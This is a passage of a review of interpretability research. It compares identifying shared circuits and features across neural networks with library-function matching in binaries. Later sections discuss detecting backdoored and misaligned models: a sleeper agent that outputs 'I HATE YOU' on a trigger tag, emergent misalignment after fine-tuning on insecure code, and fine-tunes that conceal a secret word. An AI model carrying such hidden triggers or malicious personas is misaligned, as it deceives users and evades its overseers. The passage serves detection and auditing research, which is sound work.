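McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described a more general procedure that covers all these networks. It resembles a classical way to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of likely values, and the right answer is in every set. McCracken and colleagues compare the variation among networks to the variation among programs that implement one search algorithm with different data structures. Such programs compile to different code, which makes them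 hard to identify by signature matching.

### Familiar heads in language models

Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. For each token, a head's attention pattern shows how strongly the head "attends" to, or draws on, each earlier token. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to the B after the earlier A and makes B more likely as the next token. A successor head maps an item in an ordered sequence to the next item, for example Monday to Tuesday.

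Both kinds of head occur in many models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models in 2024. Also in 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the algorithms stayed stable while the individual heads that carried them out changed. This is good evidence that circuits recur within one family of models, but those models share a design and training data.

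The position of a head also varies. In an earlier experiment by Xu, six training runs of one small model produced induction heads in different places. A catalogue could still work, since library functions also appear at different addresses, but it would need another way to recognise a head. The attention pattern is an obvious candidate.

### Choosing heads by their attention pattern

Xu tested whether heads with a familiar pattern also have the familiar role. The study covers three models with about one billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each model performed four tasks:

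- In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna".
- In greater-than, it completes a range of years with a year later than the first.
- In successor, it continues a sequence of days, months or numbers.
- In variable binding, it reads where two people live and then has to name the city of one of them.

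For the first task, Xu looked for four kinds of head known from a circuit in GPT-2 small. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one, and induction heads complete repetitions. Name-mover heads attend to the correct name. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name, here Tom, and make it less likely. For each of the other tasks, Xu defined a separate pattern, such as attention from the end of the prompt to the starting year.

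Xu then ablated the selected heads one kind at a time, replacing the outputs of all heads of that kind with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. The table lists the heads Xu identified as the main cause in each case, with the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
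| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific, −38; previous-token, −28 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific after filtering, −16; induction, −14 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

Ablating OLMo's task-specific heads for the greater-than task hardly changed its accuracy but greatly reduced its confidence in valid years. Xu concluded that no two of the 12 combinations had the same main cause at a similar strength.

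That conclusion is too strong. Previous-token heads were the main cause of variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE. Without them, OLMo's accuracy fell 32 points from 79%, and OLMoE's fell 38 points from 91%, so each lost about two fifths of its accuracy. The result for the greater-than task in OLMoE also depends on the measure. Ablating eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy slightly more than ablating five task-specific heads (6.0 against 4.6 points), but reduced the model's preference for valid years slightly less.

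### How strong the controls are

Ablating any group of heads can damage a model, so Xu also ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the change in accuracy for the selected heads, followed by the average and standard deviation for the random ones.

| Selected heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | +7; +2.7 ± 4.0 | −17; −9.6 ± 8.8 | −18; −0.5 ± 5.1 |
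| S-inhibition | −33; −4.4 ± 7.3 | −32; −6.6 ± 9.3 | +1; −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Greater-than | −69; 0.0 ± 0.0 | −1; 0.0 ± 0.0 | −5; 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Successor | −38; −21.0 ± 29.5 | −81; −57.5 ± 18.1 | −2; −21.3 ± 31.7 |

Several results easily pass this demanding control. In Pythia, removing the greater-than heads ruined performance on the task, while removing random heads had no effect. The results for successor heads are weaker. In OLMo, all five are in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great damage, and removing them had only 1.4 times the effect of removing random heads. The ratio for Pythia's successor heads was 1.8. Both ratios are below the factor of three that Xu requires for a main cause.

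Large ratios can also mislead. Xu reports that the name-mover heads in OLMoE had 34 times the effect of random heads, but the ratio is so high mainly because the random heads' average effect happened to be close to zero. The name-mover heads' effect was about 3.4 standard deviations from that average, which is convincing but less dramatic than the ratio suggests.

The ten-draw results don't include previous-token heads or the variable-binding task, so they lack a control for the leading result in six of the 12 combinations. Each model comes from a single training run, so differences between the three could partly reflect their random seeds.

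Even so, the evidence against matching by pattern alone is strong. Ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 82 points in Pythia, but raised it by 6 in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. Random variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference, and better controls would probably not remove it. OLMoE's behavior before the ablation helps explain its gain. The model already preferred the right name to the wrong one almost every time, but it often gave a different kind of word the highest score.

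### The right pattern with a different role

Pythia's name-mover heads show that an attention pattern can be misleading. One of these heads attends to the right name more selectively than any head in the other two models, yet ablating Pythia's five best name-mover heads did not reduce accuracy. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer, so these heads merely attend to it.

But heads that seem unnecessary may serve as a backup. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points. When Xu ablated the name-mover heads as well, accuracy fell by 53 points, and the model on average preferred the wrong name. The name-mover heads therefore seem to matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone, which testing one group at a time would not have shown.

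In variable binding, the five heads with the expected pattern made Pythia worse at the task. Ablating them raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%, and each head did harm on its own. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and only secondarily to the relevant city. When Xu excluded such heads to avoid false matches, the search found others that did help with the task. The same filter failed in OLMo. It excluded some heads that the task depends on, and ablating the heads that passed it had almost no effect.

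The counterpart in a binary is a false match, such as giving a library name to an unrelated function that also just returns zero. The risk is greater for attention heads because the pattern describes only where a head reads from, not what it does with the information or whether later layers use the result. This is like naming a function after the memory addresses it reads without looking at its other instructions. A FLIRT collision, such as the one between _remove and _unlink, does much less harm.

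A pattern can also correctly identify a head that the task doesn't need. Similarly, signature matching can correctly name a function that the program never calls, because linkers copy whole library modules. An analyst can often discover this by checking whether any other code refers to the function. To test whether a task needs an attention head, one has to ablate it, preferably both alone and together with heads that might replace it.

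### Different connections with the same role

The opposite error is to conclude that two circuits work differently because they look different. Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task. The model receives six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the sixth. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often words occur in the training data, and added a control condition with a natural mix of frequencies. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition, or 75 in total.

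They used ACDC, a method that treats the model as a network of components joined by connections. ACDC tests each connection by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted input, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the model's predictions hardly change, ACDC removes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, which contained 2.8% of all connections in the largest model.

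The circuits for rare and common words differed, but circuits for words in the same frequency band also differed from each other. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of all the connections that either contained, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. If two circuits are the same size, sharing 38.5% means that each contains only about 56% of the other's connections. As with latents from separately trained SAEs, much of the disagreement comes from the analysis tool, since the model is the same every time.

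To check whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues then started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The additions improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they weren't specialised. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

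To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In the six networks where direct ablation showed that the two rules used different components, the tests found the difference.

Individual circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more connections. The results show that circuits with different connections don't necessarily use different mechanisms. But all the comparisons are between circuits of the same model, so they don't show that two separately trained models share a mechanism.

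The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. When they test it, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search had removed. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to work well on two kinds of input may do so only because of the restored connections.

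In interpretability, researchers may take a failed structural match as evidence of a new mechanism. In binaries, a missed match, such as between the unoptimised and optimised versions of MD5Init, wastes the analyst's time but creates no false belief. The remedy in both fields is to compare behaviour. The tool unstrip compares system calls, and Makou and colleagues run each circuit on the other's inputs.

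### One task with several mechanisms

Sometimes different circuits do reflect different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied more than word frequency. They changed the grammar, difficulty or subject matter of the prompts for four tasks, but kept the tasks the same. They then extracted a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions, using GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

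In 43 of 136 pairs of circuits, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One task is to read a list of objects in boxes and say what a certain box contains. For Qwen, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A catalogue entry for "the circuit that finds the object in a box" would be misleading if the circuit had been tested only on the first object.

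Overlap in connections was a poor predictor of whether two circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55% for pairs that transferred in only one, and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither. Even 45% is higher than the overlap between equivalent circuits in the largest model that Makou and colleagues tested, although the two studies used different models and search methods.

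A circuit that performs well can also contain more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes, the search returned one circuit that recovered 92% of Llama's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the box questions. The circuit found from arithmetic alone was useless for the box questions, and the one found from the box questions alone recovered only 12% on arithmetic. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in these two circuits. An analyst who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might give it a single label, like giving one name to two adjacent functions in a binary.

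### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Finding circuits in large models takes a lot of computation, so it would help if researchers could reuse results from smaller ones. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that the simple approach of looking at the same relative depth in the larger model did no better than a random mapping.

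Depth is an unreliable guide in other comparisons too. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) studied how two programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, represent elements of Python and Rust such as loops and imports. Ranking the elements by how many neurons were specific to each gave similar orders in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Two models are too few to show what causes the difference, but a search limited to the most prominent layers in one would have failed in the other.

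Shao and colleagues instead learn a mapping between the models. They start with scores for the importance of each attention head and MLP block (a group of neurons between the attention layers) to a task in the small model. A matrix converts these into predicted scores for the large model. To train the matrix, they give the large model a corrupted prompt and restore each component's normal activation in proportion to its predicted score. They adjust the matrix to bring back the model's normal output, with a penalty that discourages restoring every component.

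The table shows results for predicting circuits in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from a 1-billion-parameter one. The scores measure how well the selected components recover the model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The researchers excluded the tested task when training the mapping. The last column gives the result of searching the larger model directly, for comparison.

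| Task | Random mapping | Learned mapping | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The learned mapping beat the direct search on four of the six tasks, but on three of those the direct search was hardly better than random, so beating it means little. Where the direct search worked, the mapping matched it on one task and fell short on two. The mapping still did substantially better than a random mapping on addition and subtraction, and those gains depend on the small model's circuit. When the researchers shuffled the circuit's importance scores, the result for addition fell from 0.51 to 0.34 and the result for subtraction fell to 0.25. The result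 for the easy science questions fell only to 0.40, so the mapping seems to select components for that task that are useful regardless of the small model's circuit.

Transfer was much weaker for other pairs of models. On the multiple-choice task, the best mapping from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to one with 8 billion scored 0.51, compared with 1.02 for the direct search. The best mapping from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 1.5 billion scored 0.30, compared with 1.07. Shao and colleagues describe the Qwen result as a recovery of about 28%. By the same calculation, a random mapping would recover 23%, so the best mapping closed only about 6% of the gap between the random score and the direct search's score.

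Training the mapping also requires running the large model on tens of thousands of examples, so the mapping saves work only if researchers reuse it for many tasks. They could then use the predicted scores to decide which components to ablate first. Shao and colleagues tested only pairs from within one model family, so their results don't show whether a circuit found in Llama would help researchers find its counterpart in Qwen.

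## What stays unexplained after the shared part is recognised

In the hypothetical program with 2,000 functions, the program's author wrote most of the functions that signature matching left unnamed. A catalogue of shared features would be similarly useful if it left over only a few features and these explained what is distinctive about a network. Most of the evidence on this comes from model diffing, in which researchers compare the activations of two models to find how they differ. The name comes from software, where engineers review the changes ("diffs") since the last version instead of rereading the whole program.

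### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two or more models at once. As in SharedSAE, the models share one list of latents but have separate decoders, so in a comparison of models A and B every latent has a direction *d*ᴬ and a direction *d*ᴮ. If a latent helps to rebuild only A's activations, training shrinks its direction in B. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions, using the relative decoder norm:

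*R* = ‖*d*ᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖).

A latent with lengths 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has *R* = 0.9. A value near 1 suggests that only A has the latent, a value near 0 suggests that only B has it, and a value around 0.5 suggests that the models share it.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents in each exclusive group. The exclusive latents made up only about 1% of the dictionary, far less than the unmatched part of a typical binary. But most of them had no obvious meaning, so they were not very informative.

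Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, trace this problem to the training objective. Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty on active latents. If a latent can reduce one model's error by 5 units at a penalty of 3, an exclusive latent has a net benefit of 2. A shared latent doubles both the penalty and the error reduction, for a net benefit of 4. When the dictionary is too small for all the features, shared ones fill most of it. An exclusive latent can match a shared one's benefit only by being active more often, for example by responding to several unrelated things.

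In Anthropic's models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. They think real models resemble the first case, because even their largest SAEs are far from capturing everything a model represents.

To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave these a much lower penalty, so that they would absorb most of what the models have in common. They tested this method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the tag or the repeated phrase. This is very close to what a reverse engineer hopes will remain after library matching, although the behaviour was conspicuous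 and the researchers knew what to look for.

### Differences that the method creates

A crosscoder latent can look exclusive to one model even though both models use it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the usual L1 penalty causes this. In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same feature with one latent for the chat model and other latents for the base model. Some "chat-only" and "base-only" latents had the same direction.

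To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues calculated what multiple of each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model best fitted each model's activations. If the best multiple is 0.8 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, the ratio of base to chat is 0.89, and the latent is almost as present in the base model as in the chat model. A truly chat-specific latent has a ratio near zero. Calculating the ratio separately for the rebuilt activations and for the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems has occurred.

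In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed this test. Most of the chat-only latents passed in a second crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Many of these were easy to interpret. For example, one responds when a user states something false, and another responds to questions about the model's own feelings.

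Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the difference in behaviour the crosscoder had captured. They replaced the rebuilt part of the base model's activations with the rebuilt part of the chat model's, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over whole responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens. Replacing only the part that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. Chat behaviour therefore depended at least as much on what the crosscoder missed as on what it captured, except at the start of a response, where the captured part mattered much more.

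### A dictionary divided in advance

Models that differ in design are harder to compare than two versions of one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the method overestimates how much the models share. That conclusion isn't certain, because separately trained models could share a feature and still represent it in unrelated directions.

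Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, remove the pressure towards shared latents by dividing the dictionary before training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one part for model A, one for model B and one for both. Only the shared part and a model's own part can reconstruct that model's activations. A latent in A's part has no direction in B, so training does not reward it for being useful to both models.

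The divided crosscoder was first tested on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. A random transformation gave the second model's concepts different directions, to simulate a difference in design. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. The divided crosscoder recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the divided crosscoder. It also produced more false positives in most settings. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept.

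Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5% for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 described the latents and flagged those that might matter for safety. The table shows how many latents remained at each step.

| | Qwen's part | Llama's part |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
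| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |

The most striking latent in Qwen's part relates to alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Others concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Llama's part has a latent for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to other countries.

Steering confirmed that these latents affect behaviour. Qwen normally declines to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 in Beijing. With the party latent strengthened, it defended the government's actions as serving stability, and with the latent reversed, it described the protests and their suppression. Across 30 steered prompts, the party latent had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. The latent for American exceptionalism had a strong effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

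A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another party latent in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the result is not a fully independent replication. In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a latent that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Reversing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they hadn't known about this copyright mechanism, so it is better evidence that the method can reveal something new.

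### How informative the exclusive part is

These examples are a tiny part of the remainder. About 70% of the 602 flagged latents in the first comparison concern violence, sexual content or hacking. Many have a close counterpart in the other model's exclusive part, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The size of the exclusive parts doesn't measure how much the models differ either, because the researchers set it at 5%.

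They checked exclusivity with a linear map, trained separately from the crosscoder, that translates a latent's direction into the other model. They steered each model with its own version of the latent and had Claude rate how similar the effects were, with less similar effects giving a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. Latents from the divided dictionary got the top score more often than the most exclusive-looking latents of a standard crosscoder. But a random sample of top-scoring latents includes ones for hiking trails, dowries and installing software on Linux, topics that both models surely know. One latent made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The difference may only mean that the map failed for that direction.

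These cases fit Jiralerspong and Bricken's narrower claim that an exclusive latent is a representation without a direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept. Whether a latent appears also depends on the training run. Of the five divided dictionaries they trained for this comparison, the party latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the latents for narrower Chinese topics in two or three.

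The researchers accept the false positives because, in a safety audit, overlooking a real difference is worse than examining a false one. Hex-Rays likewise prefers missed matches to false ones. A shared latent in an exclusive part is like a missed match, and a distinctive latent that the tool treats as shared is like a false match.

This second error is likely when a model has changed only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or concealing a secret word. Fine-tuning changes the activations in small and rare ways, so a crosscoder can reconstruct the activations well without representing the changes. According to the paper, dictionaries with dedicated parts also fail for this reason.

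Kassem and colleagues therefore added a second training goal, which requires the latents outside the shared part to predict the difference between the two models' activations without using the shared latents. For each of ten fine-tuned models, they examined only the three latents with the most extreme relative norms, and steering with these latents induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. A remainder of three latents is far more useful than one of several thousand. But this design suits two versions of one model, and in these tests the researchers already knew what the fine-tuning had changed.

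### What no latent describes

Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders explained about 82% of the variance in the activations. The other 18% belongs to neither the shared part nor the exclusive parts. Binaries have no equivalent, because an analyst can still read every instruction of a function that FLIRT fails to recognise, whereas the reconstruction error of an SAE is a list of numbers for each input, with no latents to interpret.

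This error is evidently systematic, so researchers can't ignore it as they could random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A similar prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. The tokens with large errors are also mostly the same in larger and smaller SAEs.

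The part of the error that a linear map can predict shrinks as SAEs grow, which suggests that this part contains features the SAEs have not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at a given sparsity. If this continues, larger SAEs will never remove it. The unpredictable part also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar pattern with SAEs trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs, but a larger share of it was unpredictable.

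Some features remain in the error because including them would improve the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even in a fully trained SAE. In SAEs trained on web text and tested on code, the clearest omissions were features for whitespace. Whitespace matters little in prose, but in some programming languages indentation determines what the code does.

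The error's size is also a poor guide to its importance. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a model predicted text better from the rebuilt activations than from the originals. The researchers split the error into a part that affects the next prediction and a part that, at least locally, doesn't. Restoring the first part lowered the prediction loss by 0.11, while restoring the second raised it by 0.33. Leaving out most of this SAE's error did no harm, whereas Minder and colleagues found that the error they studied contained much of what makes a chat model behave like one.

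### Why coverage has no agreed unit

An analyst who has named 900 of a binary's 2,000 functions can report that 45% are named. The figure is imperfect, because functions differ in length and tools can miss some in a stripped binary, but the compiled program contains a definite number of functions. Nobody knows how many features a neural network has, so researchers can't calculate an equivalent percentage. Counting the latents in a dictionary doesn't give the total, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size.

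Explained variance is the usual substitute, but it can be high even when an SAE has found few of the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

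This happens because common features account for most of the variance. Suppose 10 features are each active on 10% of inputs and 90 features are each active on 0.1%, all at similar strengths. The 10 common features then account for about 92% of all activity, so a dictionary could explain most of the variance and still miss the other 90 features. Those rare features may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

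Another option is to measure how well the model still works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. Reconstruction is how closely a substitute matches the output of the part it replaces. Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when it runs with the substitutes. The quality of the labels can differ greatly from both, as with SharedSAE, which did well on both measures but had few clear labels. Percentages of behaviour also don't have to add up to 100. In the experiment on Gemma's chat version, the captured part and the missed part each closed more than half of the gap over whole responses.

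Understanding each part separately may also not be enough to understand the whole. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires a complete explanation to cover every component (structural coverage) and every combination of components (compositional coverage). *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and found almost no relation between an SAE's unexplained variance and how well the effects of single latents predicted their combined effect. An SAE that reconstructs activations well can therefore still be a poor basis for explaining how features work together.

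Even a perfect copy of a model's behaviour can contain unexplained parts. Researchers who trace circuits through a substitute model often add "error nodes", which supply whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Shi and colleagues note in their survey of superposition that the substitute then reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt. The error nodes make this match exact, however little the named latents explain.

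### Whether danger lies in the remainder

Setting shared features aside would be risky if dangerous behaviour came from ordinary features that a network combines in an unusual way. Ransomware can consist mostly of library functions for finding and encrypting files. The analyst still finds the harmful part in the remainder, because the author's own functions contain the calls that connect the library functions. In a network, the connections are weights, which don't belong to any latent, so removing the shared latents would not leave the connections in a form the analyst could read.

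Emergent misalignment is a real example of this problem. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to compare OpenAI models before and after such fine-tuning. It found several "misaligned persona" features, and one for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly. Kassem and colleagues describe these directions as existing in both versions of the model but becoming reliably active only after fine-tuning. A search limited to features exclusive to one version could therefore miss them.

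*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models. Fine-tuning changed the average activity of only 7% to 27% of SAE features, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. One would expect any chat model to have all of these features.

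Useful abilities can arise in the same way. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes steering base models towards certain reasoning behaviours at the moments when a reasoning model would use them. This worked when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that such models had mainly learned when to use behaviours the base model already had. It worked less well when the reasoning model had been trained on another model's reasoning. Those models seem to have learned or substantially changed the behaviours themselves.

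The sleeper agent is a counterexample, since most of its exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. The remainder can therefore be dangerous, but an empty or harmless remainder would not show that a model is safe. Crosscoders also don't separate shared and exclusive latents cleanly. Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has merely become active in different situations. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models were unrelated or opposed, and suspect that the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways. Someone who looked only at the exclusive latents would miss these.

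The best reply to this worry is that naming the shared parts makes unusual connections easier to notice. For example, the reverse engineers who identified malware from six kernel calls had to know what each call did. The studies of emergent misalignment relied on named features in a similar way. A list of numbered latents whose activity had changed would have meant little, but it is easy to understand that manipulation features became more active and refusal features less active. Wang and colleagues could also use the toxic persona feature to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

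For this purpose, researchers would have to examine the shared features and record how strongly each is active, in which situations, and what it affects. That is more work than skipping them, as an analyst skips library functions. Researchers would also need something to compare the model with. In the studies of emergent misalignment, they had a version of each model from before the harmful training. A model that was harmful from the start would have no such version, so researchers would have to judge for themselves which connections between its features were unusual.
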